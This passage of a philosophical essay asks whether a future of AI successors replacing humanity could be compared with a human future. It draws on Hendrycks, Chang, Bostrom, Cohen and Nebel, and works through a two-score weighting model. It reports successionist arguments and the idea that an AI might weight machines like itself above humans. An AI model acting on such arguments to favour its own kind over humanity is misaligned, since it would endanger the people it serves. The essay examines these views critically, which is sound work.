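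Hendrycks writes that "Shapley prevents replacement", but the formula only makes replacement harder to justify. Suppose the members of a human community have a wellbeing of 60 each and together carry all of its pattern, so its total is 60. If successors with a wellbeing of 90 replace them and carry a fifth of the pattern, the new total is 0.2 × 90, or 18, however many successors there are. The humans' total is higher, but the successors' would be higher if their wellbeing were above 300, or if they carried 70% of the pattern, which would give them a total of 63. An AI civilisation deeply shaped by human history could therefore be an acceptable replacement under the formula, even though no human remained.

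Adding successors without removing anyone gives a different result. Hendrycks shows that a vast number of barely happy newcomers would lower the community's total by taking over credit for the shared tiles from happier people. If the shared tiles were a fifth of the pattern and the newcomers had a wellbeing of 1, the total would fall by almost 0.2 × 59, or about 12. By the same calculation, adding newcomers who are happier than we are would raise the total, by up to 6 if their wellbeing were 90.

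All these sums put human and machine wellbeing on one scale. Hendrycks leaves open whether wellbeing is pleasure, the satisfaction of preferences or something else, so he doesn't explain how to find the exchange rate between the two. If any rate from 0.5 to 4 were reasonable, the successors' total of 18 could be anywhere from 9 to 72, and the comparison with 60 would again have no settled answer. A precise rate matters less when successors carry very little of our pattern. If they carried a twentieth of it, their total would be 18 at the highest rate, still below 60.

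Weighting by connectedness can also favor an AI over most humans. In Hendrycks's rough estimates for a typical person, which he calls illustrative, the person herself has 0.577 of the total, her spouse 0.093, a close AI companion 0.070 if it is conscious, and her best friend 0.020. All 7.8 billion foreign strangers together have about 0.005, so the AI companion counts roughly fourteen times as much as they do. The formula therefore doesn't support favoring humanity as such. Connectedness also fades over time, so our remote descendants would count for little.

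An AI can apply the formula to its own pattern and give most weight to machines like itself. Hendrycks intends this because he wants humans and machines to share one ethical theory. His answer is to give AI systems their own reason to keep us. If a system has years of private history with particular people, losing them would destroy part of its pattern. He adds that today's most advanced AI will be obsolete tomorrow, so it has reason to support a rule against discarding older partners. These are reasons for a machine to protect humans, but they don't show that a human future is better. They also depend on the machine's history. Under the same formula, a successor that had developed without us would treat every human as a stranger and lose very little of its pattern if we disappeared.

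## Whether human and alien futures share any standard of comparison

We can use human values to rank a human future against an alien one only if those values apply to what the alien future contains. Suppose alien minds spent a billion years on pursuits with no human counterpart. A person might find that nothing she cares about tells her whether those years were well spent. If no standard applied to both futures, there would be no basis for comparing them. There are several reasons to doubt that two futures ever lack a shared standard, though none guarantees that any particular pair can be ranked.

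### Very good things and very poor ones

Chang's argument about Mozart and the sculptors starts with an easy comparison. Mozart clearly ranks above Talentlessi, the worst sculptor in her sequence, even though they work in different arts. She calls this a nominal-notable comparison because it sets a pitiful example of one kind of thing against a superb example of another. She thinks such a comparison usually refutes the claim that two kinds of good are too different to compare at all.

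In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, Chang applies the idea to happiness and the pleasure of eating. She imagines God asking what would add more to the life of a woman called Mary. The happiness of a good romantic relationship would add more than her favourite dessert, but the best meal she will ever eat would add more than the happiness of birthday greetings from a distant acquaintance. Even if happiness and the pleasure of eating were incomparable in the abstract, particular instances could still be comparable.

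The same could hold for human and alien goods. In one possible future, a few dozen people spend a dull afternoon before humanity dies out, while in another, a great alien civilisation gets everything it values for a billion years. Anyone who accepts that alien goods are good at all will find it hard to deny that the second is better.

But Talentlessi is a weak model for this argument. He is presumably both less original and less skilled than Mozart, so ranking them doesn't require weighing originality against skill. Mary's case is more useful because the meal and the friendly greeting each give her something the other lacks, yet one of them clearly adds more to her life.

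Nick Bostrom also relies on an extreme contrast, between someone who grows up in poverty and isolation and dies of a painful illness at 15 and someone who dies at 80 after a life of love, creativity and achievement. He acknowledges that people may not always be able to make such assessments, but the example shows that they can sometimes tell which of two lives is better for the person who lives it. The philosopher Andrés Vaccari replies in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* that this doesn't help us predict what will benefit later generations with quite different lives. The example is also easy partly because both lives are human. We know what a superb human life looks like, but we could mistake a superb alien pursuit for pointless repetition, or a worthless one for something magnificent. We could be confident that an alien future was poor if it lasted only an afternoon, but it would be much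 harder to be confident that one was superb.

These comparisons also assume that some standard applies to both items, which is the point in dispute. But a standard can apply to something that scores nothing by it. Chang points out that a lamp, unlike the number four, is the kind of thing that could be tasty, though lamps are not. A future without happiness seems more like the lamp, because it is a history of the world, and such a history can contain happiness, although this one does not. Roden's swarm of processors may be neither well off nor badly off, but the future in which it exists still has some amount of welfare, even if that amount is zero. Familiar standards therefore apply to alien futures more widely than to alien minds.

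Scoring a future at zero for happiness leaves out whatever else might be good about it, so an overall comparison needs a broader standard. Chang allows such a standard to be just a list. "Goodness as a career" might only mean salary, interest, colleagues and time for family life, and a particular janitor's job can still be worse by that standard than a particular philosopher's job. Someone could likewise put human goods and alien goods on one list and call it "goodness as a future". The list would apply to both futures, but it wouldn't determine how much each item counts.

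### Suffering and other shared concerns

If humans and aliens cared about some of the same things, people could compare the two futures without understanding any alien goods. Freedom from suffering is the obvious candidate for a shared value, and even Agar's species-relativism allows for it. If only one future were full of agony, that would be a strong reason to rank the other higher, whatever else they contained.

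But suffering alone is too narrow a standard. It ranks all futures without suffering as equal, so an empty world does as well as the happiest one. People would also have to identify suffering in minds very different from their own. Even within one species, Browning could not tell whether one otter enjoyed its crayfish more than another did.

Humans and machines might also agree about health, security, knowledge and resources. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), co-written by the philosopher William MacAskill, explains why such agreement may not last. Some philosophers think a life goes well when it is pleasant, and others think it goes well when the person gets what she wants. Both groups recommend good health, but neither thinks health is valuable in itself. Once everyone is healthy and technology can shape lives much more precisely, their recommendations will differ. The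 most pleasant possible life might be one of uniform bliss in which a person has hardly any wants left, and the second group might think such a life was getting worse.

Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same place and walk ten metres in any direction will still be close together, but after 100 miles they may be very far apart. Humans and machines could similarly cooperate for centuries on energy and defence, then discover that they wanted these things for entirely different purposes. This makes whole futures especially hard to compare, because most of a very long future would come after everyone had enough energy and security.

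This argument is weaker against suffering than against health, since most people think suffering is bad in itself. But using suffering as a shared standard may still impose one side's view on the other. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that humans have devoted themselves to doing what ants want. In the last of the paper's seven fictional memoirs, humans have set up a council to work out what ants would want if they understood everything humans understand. The council might decide to maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but Conitzer points out that this would mostly reflect the council's own ideas about what is good for ants.

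People who compared an alien future with ours by how much suffering each contained would be in the council's position. Yudkowsky and Soares would not object, since they think people have to judge by human values. But this means a standard can apply to both futures without both sides accepting it.

Humans may also disagree among themselves about what makes life better. Vaccari complains that Bostrom keeps appealing to what "most of us" want, and cites Ryuichi Ida's observation that Japan and other Asian cultures shaped by Buddhism and Confucianism tend not to share the values behind transhumanism. Agar once proposed judging changes to the human genome by values that are clearly desirable across cultures, but Vaccari thinks such values have proved harder to find than expected. A shared dislike of agony is more secure than most of the values people might propose.

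### What people would value if they knew the alien life

Bostrom uses the philosopher David Lewis's theory of value to bring unfamiliar goods under a human standard. Lewis held that, roughly, something is a value for us if we would be disposed to value it once we were fully acquainted with it. Agar gives the example of a music lover who does not yet understand Bach's Mass in B Minor. The Mass may already be among his musical values, because he would enjoy it if he knew it properly. Bostrom thinks some posthuman goods may also be among our values now, even though we lack the faculties to appreciate them.

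If he is right, human standards may still apply to Faggella's as yet unimagined kinds of moral value. We would compare the two futures by asking which one people would favour if they were fully acquainted with both. They would not have to give up their current values, because the question is what those values already commit them to.

Vaccari objects that something unknown cannot be a reason. Someone who has never tried kite-surfing can have reasons to try it, because she knows that it is safe and that she enjoys flying and taking risks. No one has comparable knowledge about the remote posthuman goods Bostrom has in mind, so Vaccari thinks pursuing them requires a leap of faith. Agar compares Bostrom to someone prepared to buy a house without seeing it.

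Vaccari's objection is too strong if it means people must understand a good before they can have any reason to seek it. The music lover has a reason to listen to the Mass again if a friend who shares his taste tells him that it repays the effort. But her advice is useful because she knows the music and her past recommendations have been good. Nobody yet knows both human and posthuman life, so there is no such adviser. The objection also concerns the reasons people have now. People might still favour the alien future if they knew it, in which case the ranking would exist but be unknown.

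Agar raises a different problem. Posthumans with a much keener sense of smell might come to love the scent of dog excrement. Bostrom's account seems to imply that this scent is already among our values, which Agar sees no reason to accept. Full acquaintance might also make people reject things they value now. Bostrom therefore needs to distinguish learning about a good from becoming a creature that likes different things. When the music lover learns to enjoy Bach, he keeps his own ears and taste, unlike someone who is given a dog's nose and a dog's pleasures.

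Bostrom pictures the possible ways of living as regions in a space. The human and animal regions partly overlap, and a larger posthuman region contains both. If that picture were accurate, posthumans could know everything we value and more, which would make them well placed to compare human and posthuman lives. Vaccari replies that we could just as easily picture a series of separate worlds of perception, none wider than any other. A bat can find moths by echo and a human can read, but neither life contains the other. Vaccari adds that even Bostrom's picture gives people no reason to explore one part of the larger region over another. Becoming posthuman could mean acquiring gills, wings or eyes that see the whole electromagnetic spectrum.

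In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul explains why even first-hand acquaintance may not settle the matter. She distinguishes experiences that teach a person something they could not have learned otherwise, such as tasting a durian, from experiences that also change what the person cares about, as having a child often does. Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Everyone who has accepted says that life as a vampire is wonderful and that no human could understand why. But becoming vampires may have given them the preferences that make them glad they accepted.

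Becoming acquainted with an alien life would probably both give a person new knowledge and change her preferences. Suppose a woman favours the human future, becomes an alien and then favours the alien future. Her new knowledge supports her later judgement, but her new preferences alone might explain why she changed her mind. Bostrom would need to show that the new knowledge was responsible.

One way to test for a shared standard would be to turn some humans into aliens and some aliens into humans, then ask both groups which future they favour. If both favoured the alien future, it would be harder to attribute their agreement to the changes they had gone through. If each group favoured the life it had ended up with, their testimony would not help to rank the futures.

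Conitzer doubts that such questions always have answers. The humans in his last memoir build spaceships that carry ants at close to the speed of light, so that time passes more slowly on board and the ants see other colonies develop faster. The council has decided that ants would probably want this. Conitzer suspects that it may be meaningless to ask what ants would want here, because an ant that understood relativity would be quite different from any actual ant. There would also be many ways to make an ant clever enough, and the resulting ants might want different things. Human beings could likewise learn to understand alien life by several routes and reach different conclusions. Bostrom's test would then give several standards of comparison, and we would need a further argument to choose among them.

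### Whether alien values could be completely foreign

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that we cannot make sense of a way of thinking that is wholly untranslatable into our own. If he was right, and his argument covers values as well as beliefs, then a civilisation we could recognise as having values could not be entirely foreign to us.

Davidson assumes that to have a conceptual scheme is to have a language, and that two languages express the same scheme if speakers can translate one into the other. A completely foreign scheme would therefore be a language we could not translate at all. We might count it as a language because its sentences fit the facts, which Davidson takes to mean that most of them are true. But we understand what it is for a sentence to be true by knowing what it says. The German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is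 true if and only if snow is white, and stating that condition in English amounts to translating the sentence. Davidson concludes that we cannot make sense of a language that is largely true and wholly untranslatable.

He also considers schemes that are only partly foreign. Suppose a ketch sails past and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The friend may have mistaken one kind of boat for the other, or he may use the word "yawl" differently. We can work out which only by assuming he is right about most other things, such as that there is a boat and it is on the water. To interpret anyone, we have to find a great deal of agreement, and we can identify disagreements only against that background.

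Davidson later extended this approach to desires and values. To see a creature as acting, we have to credit it with desires as well as beliefs, and we do that by finding some point in what it does. If a machine carried copper to a furnace every day and nobody could find any purpose in this, we would have little reason to say it valued anything. Davidson's argument would rule out the extreme case in which aliens clearly have values but share none of ours.

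We could understand an alien mind and still share little of what it values for its own sake. A paperclip maximiser, for example, has accurate beliefs about steel, chooses efficient methods and wants more factories because factories make paperclips. All of this makes sense to us, but we see nothing good in its goal. Understanding a mind seems to require a lot of agreement about facts and methods, but perhaps very little about what is worth achieving. And even people who share all their values can weigh them differently.

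Thomas Nagel challenged Davidson's argument itself. He imagined people who never develop beyond the mental age of nine and cannot grasp some of what adults think about. If one of them argued as Davidson does, she would wrongly conclude that there was nothing to grasp. Conitzer's ants are in a similar position. In one of the memoirs, humans breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them next to colonies for the satisfaction of killing the ants, and no one could explain to an ant what a farm is. Human thought exists even though ants cannot translate it. Davidson could reply that ants have no language, so their failure to translate ours shows little about creatures that do. If Nagel is right, though, a standard could apply to both futures even if only the more intelligent side could understand it.

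### A model with two scores

These arguments make it likely that people could at least put human and alien goods on a common list. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates what would follow if they could agree on the items but not on how much each one counts.

Suppose each future gets one score for human goods and another for alien goods. The human future scores 10 for human goods and 2 for alien goods, because humans achieve a little of what aliens value without trying to. The successor's future scores 3 and 20. Let w be the weight on human goods and 1 − w the weight on alien goods, and suppose every value of w from 0.5 to 0.9 is admissible. The human future then totals 10w + 2(1 − w), or 2 + 8w, and the successor's totals 3w + 20(1 − w), or 20 − 17w.

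The two totals are equal when w is 0.72. The successor's future is better at lower weights and the human future is better at higher ones, so neither is better on every admissible weighting. Each total changes linearly with w, so a future that is better than another at both 0.5 and 0.9 is also better at every weight in between.

| Future | Human goods | Alien goods | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 0.9 | Compared with the human future |
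|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human future | 10 | 2 | 6 | 9.2 | – |
| Successor | 3 | 20 | 11.5 | 4.7 | Unranked |
| Improved successor | 4 | 21 | 12.5 | 5.7 | Unranked |
| Empty world | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Worse |
| Successor that keeps human goods | 11 | 20 | 15.5 | 11.9 | Better |

Applying the small-improvement test again shows that the first two futures are not equally good. The improved successor is better than the original by exactly one point on every weighting, but still worse than the human future at any weight above 0.76.

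The other two rows show that the failure of ranking is limited. An empty world is worse than both the human future and the successor's on every admissible weighting, and so is any other future without value, such as one of machines that feel nothing and achieve nothing worthwhile. The successor that keeps human goods is ahead of the human future on both scores, so it ranks higher on every weighting, even if people can agree on nothing about the weights. Someone who thought human and alien goods had no common standard could still see that it did better by each separate standard.

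A large enough advantage in alien goods can also make up for a shortage of human ones. If the successor's score for human goods stays at 3, its future is worse than ours on every admissible weighting when its score for alien goods is below 9, and better on every one when that score is above 65. Between those scores, the two futures are unranked. This result depends on capping the weight of human goods at 0.9. If human goods could be given all the weight, no amount of alien goods would make up for the shortage.

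Chang's extreme cases could help to set these limits. If people were sure that a magnificent alien future scoring 0 and 100 would be better than the human one, that would rule out any w above about 0.91. If they were also sure that a feeble alien future scoring 0 and 5 would be worse, that would rule out any w below about 0.23. These two judgements would make many futures comparable, but they would leave the human future and the original successor unranked, because 0.72 lies well inside the remaining range.

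The model requires people to score alien goods, although they may be unable to recognise a high score. A weight of 0.5 means nothing until someone fixes the units, and there is no obvious way to decide how much alien achievement should count as one point. The model also adds the two scores together, whereas Yudkowsky's examples suggest that a future missing one crucial good may be nearly worthless whatever else it has. And because the model includes only good things, it cannot represent a future in which people or machines suffer.

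### Whether greater intelligence would settle the weights

If a superintelligent machine could show whether the correct value of w was above or below 0.72, it could rank the two futures without finding the exact value. The successor's future would be better if w were 0.6, for example, and the human future would be better if it were 0.8.

In a 2025 article, McCay argued that a machine might excel at many cognitive tasks and still be unable to rationally resolve conflicts between incommensurable values. He calls such a system "super-ish" rather than superintelligent. He expects the problem to make it harder to align AI with human values and to slow the automation of legal work, where lawyers have to weigh justice against efficiency and rights against risk.

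Whether this would be a defect depends on why the machine could not resolve the conflict. If one weight is correct and the machine cannot find it, its knowledge is incomplete. But if every weight from 0.5 to 0.9 is admissible, finding no ranking would be correct, and insisting on 0.6 would be a mistake. McCay recommends building models that can recognise choices of this kind.

His later post, *An incommensurability benchmark*, accepts that AI systems might get better at such choices and suggests a kind of Turing test to measure their progress. Examiners could check whether a system gave the right answer in easy cases, such as preferring a future that is ahead on both scores. They could also check whether it ever swapped one option for another and then ended up with something worse than it had turned down, as Sartre's student did when he took the more dangerous passage to Britain. They could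 not mark it on whether it chose the right weight, because they wouldn't know what that was.

There are good reasons to expect superintelligent advice to reduce moral disagreement. Forethought notes that many apparent disagreements about morality are about facts, as when two people disagree about legalising euthanasia because they expect different consequences. Others come from errors in reasoning that people would admit if someone pointed them out. AI could help with both. It might also let each person run billions of simulated processes of reflection, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years.

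According to the essay, this still probably wouldn't bring everyone to the same view. People would begin from different values and reflect in different ways, and they might rely on advisers that engineers had trained differently. They could then reach different conclusions even if none of them made a factual or logical mistake. In the model, one person might settle on 0.6 and another on 0.8.

Past agreement doesn't show that future reflection will lead to one answer either. Many societies have moved towards liberal values over the past few centuries, but Forethought offers several explanations that don't involve discovering moral truths. Liberal societies may have prospered under industrial conditions that will not last, or countries may have conformed in order to trade and avoid war. After intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a divine revelation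 in 1890 and the Church gave up polygamy. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. If humans and powerful successors came to agree about w, the successors' power might explain the agreement.

Agreement and disagreement are both imperfect evidence about whether a correct weight exists. People could disagree forever about a question that has an answer, and they could all settle on 0.6 when 0.8 was equally admissible. Today's disagreement could be due to ignorance or confusion. If careful reasoners who knew all the facts still disagreed, that would be better, though still inconclusive, evidence for a range of admissible weights.

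Conitzer thinks a lot depends on whether moral realism is true. If there are facts about right and wrong, a superintelligent AI is more likely than we are to discover them, and people might feel more comfortable about leaving decisions to it. He also asks whether they would accept the answer if it was that humanity should gradually go extinct and leave the universe to a society of lizards. But even a realist need not expect the AI to find a ranking, because one of the facts about value could be that neither future is better.

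If realism is false, the weights may depend on who does the reflecting, and a successor might develop moral views that no human had given it. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) says that to have an ethics of its own, a machine would have to derive moral principles for itself, intend to act on them and revise them when it found inconsistencies. He compares such a machine to AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players and found new strategies that professionals then studied and adopted.

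People might learn from a successor's way of weighing goods as Go players learned from AlphaGo, and some might come to prefer it to their own. But Go players could check AlphaGo's strategies by seeing whether they won games. The closest check on a weighting is whether it gives the right answers in the easy cases, and in the model every weight from 0.5 to 0.9 does, so the check can't decide between them.

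## Whether incomparability gives a reason to preserve humanity

Suppose that the human future and a successor's future really are incomparable, and that people still have to choose between them. The lack of proof that switching to the successor's future would be an improvement doesn't favor keeping the human one, because an enthusiast for AI successors could argue just as well for switching on the grounds that nobody has shown it would make things worse.

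### Choosing when neither future is better

A common rule of choice is to pick an option that is at least as good as every alternative, which economists call an optimal option. No one can follow this rule when choosing between two incomparable futures, because neither is at least as good as the other. A more permissive rule is to pick a maximal option, meaning one that no alternative is better than. The two rules agree when all the options can be compared, but when some cannot, there may be several maximal options and no optimal one.

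If the human future and the successor's future are incomparable, the permissive rule lets people choose either. Neither future is better, so successionists lose their main reason for replacing humanity, because arguments like Shiller's depend on the claim that the machine future would be better. Their opponents also lose a reason, since they can't claim that replacing humanity would make the world worse. The permission doesn't extend to successors whose futures are worse than ours. If a universe of paperclips is worse than a flourishing human civilisation, the rule forbids choosing the paperclips when both are available.

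Chang would not accept that incomparable options are simply permissible. She thinks a choice is justified by how the alternatives compare, so nothing could justify choosing one truly incomparable option over another. The economist Mandler is less strict. He argues in *Economics without Preferences* that when goods do not supply different amounts of one common benefit, people may have conflicting judgments about a trade-off and never form a preference, without being irrational. On either view, incomparability applies equally to both futures, so it can't by itself favour humanity.

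The permissive rule has a weakness when people choose more than once, as Sartre's student did. In the two-score model, the human future scored 10 for human goods and 2 for alien goods, the successor's scored 3 and 20, and any weight on human goods from 0.5 to 0.9 was admissible. Suppose people hand over to this successor, and its machines soon give way to a civilisation that imitates human life a little less well, scoring 9 and 1. The rule allows both steps because each new future is unranked against the one it replaces. But the final future is one point worse than the human future on every weighting.

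A policy of leaving the present arrangement only for something at least as good would prevent this. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, explains why people tend to cling to what they have, and does so without assuming that their preferences change with what they own. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, reads him as saying that a person with incomplete preferences can follow such a policy to avoid ending up worse off after a series of choices. Since humanity is what we have now, the policy would rule out replacing it with any incomparable successor.

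This is probably as close as incomparability comes to supporting humanity, and the support is weak. Under the same policy, machines should keep their own civilisation once they were in charge. People could also avoid the loss by handing over the world only under a plan that excluded the later step. Many people would hold on to what they have, but that doesn't make the support stronger. *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice* (Gerasimou, 2012) offers a model in which people who cannot compare their options postpone the choice or stay with the status quo. The model helps to explain that behaviour but doesn't show that it is justified, which is what someone choosing a future needs to know.

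### Cohen on keeping what exists

G. A. Cohen's conservatism about value gives a more direct reason to keep humanity. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), Cohen defends a bias towards retaining what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. He distinguishes valuing a thing for the amount or type of value in it from valuing it as the particular thing it is. Cohen thinks a museum that destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one treats the old statue as a mere container of beauty.

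Nebel illustrates Cohen's principle with the Book of Job. God lets Satan destroy Job's family and wealth, and later gives him ten more children and twice as many animals as before. Job still has reason to wish that his first children had lived, however fine the new ones are. Nebel thinks that valuing something can be like loving someone in this respect. He claims that if the principle is true, a preference for the status quo is sometimes fully rational, but he doesn't offer a new argument for the principle or defend it from objections.

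Mogensen explains in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that some philosophers consider humanity itself a proper object of conservative valuing, whereas others want to prevent extinction because so many flourishing people could live in the future. Frick (2020) draws the same contrast in *On the survival of humanity*, between maximising the number of happy lives and sustaining humanity as the appropriate response to its final value, meaning the value it has for its own sake. Successors could supply enormous numbers of happy lives, so only the appeal to final value gives people a reason to preserve humanity in particular.

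This reason does not depend on incomparability, since it would exist even if the successor's future were better than ours. But incomparability makes it easier to act on. Bader (2013), reviewing Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other*, states the view as a formula. We should replace an existing thing x with y only if y is better than x by more than Δ(x), the extra value that x has as an existing particular. Cohen admits that people who follow his view will sometimes turn down a gain in value to keep a particular thing. If the two futures are incomparable, though, someone who keeps humanity for this reason does not give up a better future.

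Whether Cohen's reason settles the choice depends on what kind of reason it is. If it adds value to the human future, that value may be too small to settle the choice, like the graduate's $500 raise. In the two-score model, the successor's future is ahead by 5.5 points when human goods are weighted at 0.5. Adding 3 points to the human total because humanity already exists leaves the futures unranked, while adding 6 puts the human future ahead on every admissible weighting.

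Cohen's reason could instead be a requirement to respect existing things, separate from the goods that people weigh. Bader reads Cohen as proposing extra value, but finds it more promising to say that existing things have a status we must respect. A defender of humanity has a further reason to agree with Bader. If two futures are both permissible in terms of their value, even a weak requirement of respect could decide between them, and it would not have to be worth 5.5 points to do so.

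Nebel points out that conservatism gives no reason to keep injustice and harm, because they have negative value, and he believes that they usually matter more than preserving valuable things. The pyramids, for example, came from a society that kept slaves. Sutton, who thinks humanity's record is pretty bad, might say something similar about our species. But cruelty is easier to separate from friendship than a successionist needs it to be, since people have abolished slavery in many places without replacing humanity.

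### What there is to preserve

Cohen's principle protects things that exist, and most of the human future does not exist yet. According to Bader, Cohen also counts future things as existing if they will exist whatever we choose. The people of the year 3000 do not meet this condition, because the choice between the two futures determines whether there will be any. In Shiller's proposal, everyone alive today lives out a natural life. A conservative who objects to humanity ending this way must therefore want to preserve something other than particular people.

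The obvious thing to preserve is humanity, but it's unclear what humanity is. The essay *‘Humanity’* argues that most people treat it as something like a corporation, independent of its members, rather than as simply all the humans now living. The essay adds that Frick asks what humanity's survival consists in but leaves the question open. If it consists in the continuation of a culture, machines that kept our languages, music and institutions going might preserve humanity without any human beings. If it requires biological descent, no machine could preserve humanity, and the conservative has to explain why descent matters so much.

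*Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel 2021) raises several objections to Cohen's version of the principle. We have no reason to make a sandcastle last forever, although it may be valuable for its own sake. We also have no reason to prolong a pleasant sensation when a more pleasant one could replace it. And if someone found a forged second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* and could swap it for the lost original, Cohen's principle would give her a reason to keep the forgery and no reason to recover the original.

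The sandcastle is relevant because Faggella's image of a torch suggests that humanity, too, is supposed to pass something on and then end. Nebel compares such cases to a conversation, which may be worse if it is cut short but is not better if it drags on past its natural end. A conversation has a natural end because the speakers have an aim. Nobody started humanity with an aim, so it is hard to see what would count as its natural end or who could say that we had reached it.

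Samuel Scheffler's version, which Nebel also discusses, ties the reason to people's attitudes. If we value something worth valuing, we have reason to preserve it. We can only value what we are acquainted with, so we cannot yet value successors that do not yet exist, and the reason favours humanity for now. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, likewise starts from people's attachment to things in their lives and their suffering when they lose them. These accounts explain why humanity's end would matter to people who care about humanity, but do less to explain why it should matter to the researcher at Faggella's symposium who was content for humans not to survive. Nebel objects to Scheffler that we have reason to save a great work of art even if no one appreciates it.

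Nebel himself proposes that we have reason to preserve something worth caring about for its own sake when, and because, survival is good for it. He combines this with the widely held view that coming into existence cannot be better for someone than never existing, since if she had never existed, there would have been no one for whom things went worse. Together, these claims explain why preserving differs from creating, because killing a person is usually bad for her, but not creating a successor isn't bad for it. This conflicts directly with Shiller's argument, in which the happiness of those we might create is a reason to create them.

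But Shiller's gradual extinction would not cut short anyone's life either. Nebel's principle gives a reason against it only if humanity, as distinct from individual humans, can fare well or badly. Nebel is inclined to think that ecosystems, sculptures and friendships can, and that a friendship is worse off for ending early. Someone who agrees could say the same of humanity. If only sentient beings can fare well or badly, the principle gives a strong reason not to kill people, but no reason to have children so that the species continues.

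### Successors could appeal to the same principle

Cohen's principle protects whatever valuable things exist, so it would protect successors too once they exist. Bader bases an objection on this. Suppose we replace x with y. We lose x and its extra value Δ(x), but y, once it exists, has extra value Δ(y). If we count both, the extra values may cancel out, and the principle then gives no reason to keep x. Cohen could refuse to count y's extra value beforehand, because it depends on our choosing y. People would then have reason to dread the replacement but, once it had happened, reason to be glad of it or at least not to mind.

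The principle can also lock in a bad choice. Suppose, in invented units, that humanity is worth 100, successor Y would be worth 110, successor Z would be worth 130, and whatever already exists gets a bonus of 25. Z is better than humanity by 30, which is enough to justify replacing humanity, but Y is better by only 10, which is not enough. If engineers make the mistake of replacing humanity with Y anyway, Z is then better than the existing civilisation by only 20, so by the same principle nobody should replace Y with Z. Being first therefore matters a great deal on Cohen's view, which gives people a reason to be careful about which machines they create.

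Bader identifies another consequence of Cohen's view, which bears on Sutton's belief that succession is inevitable. If y will replace x whatever anyone does, Cohen counts both as existing things, and his principle favours each of them. If their extra values are equal, the principle gives no reason to regret the change. Anyone using Cohen's view to defend humanity therefore has to deny that succession is inevitable. That seems reasonable, since people are still deciding which machines to build.

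People's wish to keep old things may also have a simpler explanation. *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that someone who only wants to promote value can explain many of Cohen's cases by treating historical significance as valuable for its own sake. Humanity has a long history and a new machine civilisation would have almost none. But people would then have to weigh that history against the other goods the successor offers, and the successor would build up its own history in time. The paper adds that people may still have stronger reason to preserve historically significant things than to promote them, which would restore part of Cohen's view.

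### The reversal test

A critic may suspect that all these arguments are excuses for preferring what is familiar. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) reviews evidence that people often favour an option just because it is the status quo. In one study, researchers offered Californian electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. Of those who already had very reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that other group, 58.3% kept their service and 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

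Bostrom and Ord propose a way to detect this bias. If someone thinks increasing some quantity, such as human intelligence, would be bad, we ask whether reducing it would be good. If she thinks that would be bad too, she is claiming that the present level is better than those on either side of it. Few levels can have this property, so it would be a coincidence if the present one did. She has to explain why it does, and if she can't, we have reason to suspect bias.

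We can apply the test to successors by asking how different the minds that run the world should be from present human minds. Hardly anyone who opposes a move towards machine minds wants a move back towards the minds of our remote ancestors. An opponent who thinks both moves would make the world worse has to explain why minds like ours happen to be the best ones to run it. Someone who believes the futures are incomparable doesn't have to explain this, because she holds that the machine future is neither better nor worse than ours.

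Her preference for humanity is still open to question, because Nebel applies the test to preferences of any kind, not only to judgements about consequences. She would have to give a reason for preferring one of two unranked futures. Cohen's principle provides one, since a change in either direction would damage or destroy something valuable that exists. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the reason to preserve what we have may be weaker than the reasons for change.

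The test is also less reliable for succession than for small enhancements. Bostrom and Ord designed it for quantities that vary continuously, and they note that it is less conclusive for very large changes. Replacing humanity with machines is about as large a change as anyone has proposed. A wide range of a quantity is more likely than a narrow one to contain a best point, so it is less of a coincidence if a large move in either direction from the middle would make things worse.

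Holm's conclusion that assessing the posthuman future is close to impossible suggests another reply. A bias distorts an estimate, so if nobody can estimate how good the posthuman future would be, there is nothing to distort. This would protect someone who declines to judge from the charge of bias, but not someone who says that the posthuman future would be worse. Bostrom and Ord would probably not accept the reply even for someone who declines to judge. They point out that people who marry or support a major social reform can't calculate the long-term consequences either and have to rely on intuition, where Bostrom and Ord expect bias to do the most damage. A person who makes no estimate may still choose the familiar future because it is familiar.

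### Committing to one future

If the two futures are on a par, Chang's account of choice offers a reason to keep humanity that doesn't depend on the status quo. She holds that when the reasons people already have do not favour either option, a person can commit herself to one of them, and that this commitment, unlike a coin toss, gives her a new reason to pursue it. For example, someone who could have been happy with either of two partners may commit herself to one, which gives her reasons to stay with him that she did not have before.

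People could similarly commit themselves to humanity by having children or devoting themselves to work that only later generations will finish. But Sutton could equally commit himself to the machines. A commitment creates a reason that did not exist beforehand, so that reason cannot have required anyone to make the commitment.

The larger difficulty is that Chang's account fits choices that belong to one person, while a choice between futures for humanity also requires an account of who is entitled to make it. The graduate can commit herself to adventure without affecting anyone else's career, but a researcher who commits himself to machine successors and builds them may settle the future for eight billion people who committed themselves to something else. A whole society could perhaps make a commitment together, as it does when it adopts a constitution. Until it does, the fact that both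 futures are on a par doesn't entitle anyone to decide for everyone.

### Rights and consent

People alive now have rights that do not depend on how the two futures compare. It would be wrong to kill or sterilise them to make room for machines, whether the machine future was worse than ours, incomparable with it or far better. Bostrom and Ord explicitly allow for such constraints, because their test concerns only the consequences of a change.

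Nebel gives an example of how a moral constraint can conflict with the best outcome. Two strangers are drowning, and I can save both by taking a lifebuoy from my mother, who would then drown. Taking it would be better if only the number of deaths mattered. Many people think it would still be wrong, partly because I would be killing someone and partly because she is my mother. The same objection could be made to a machine civilisation that began by killing people, however well it turned out.

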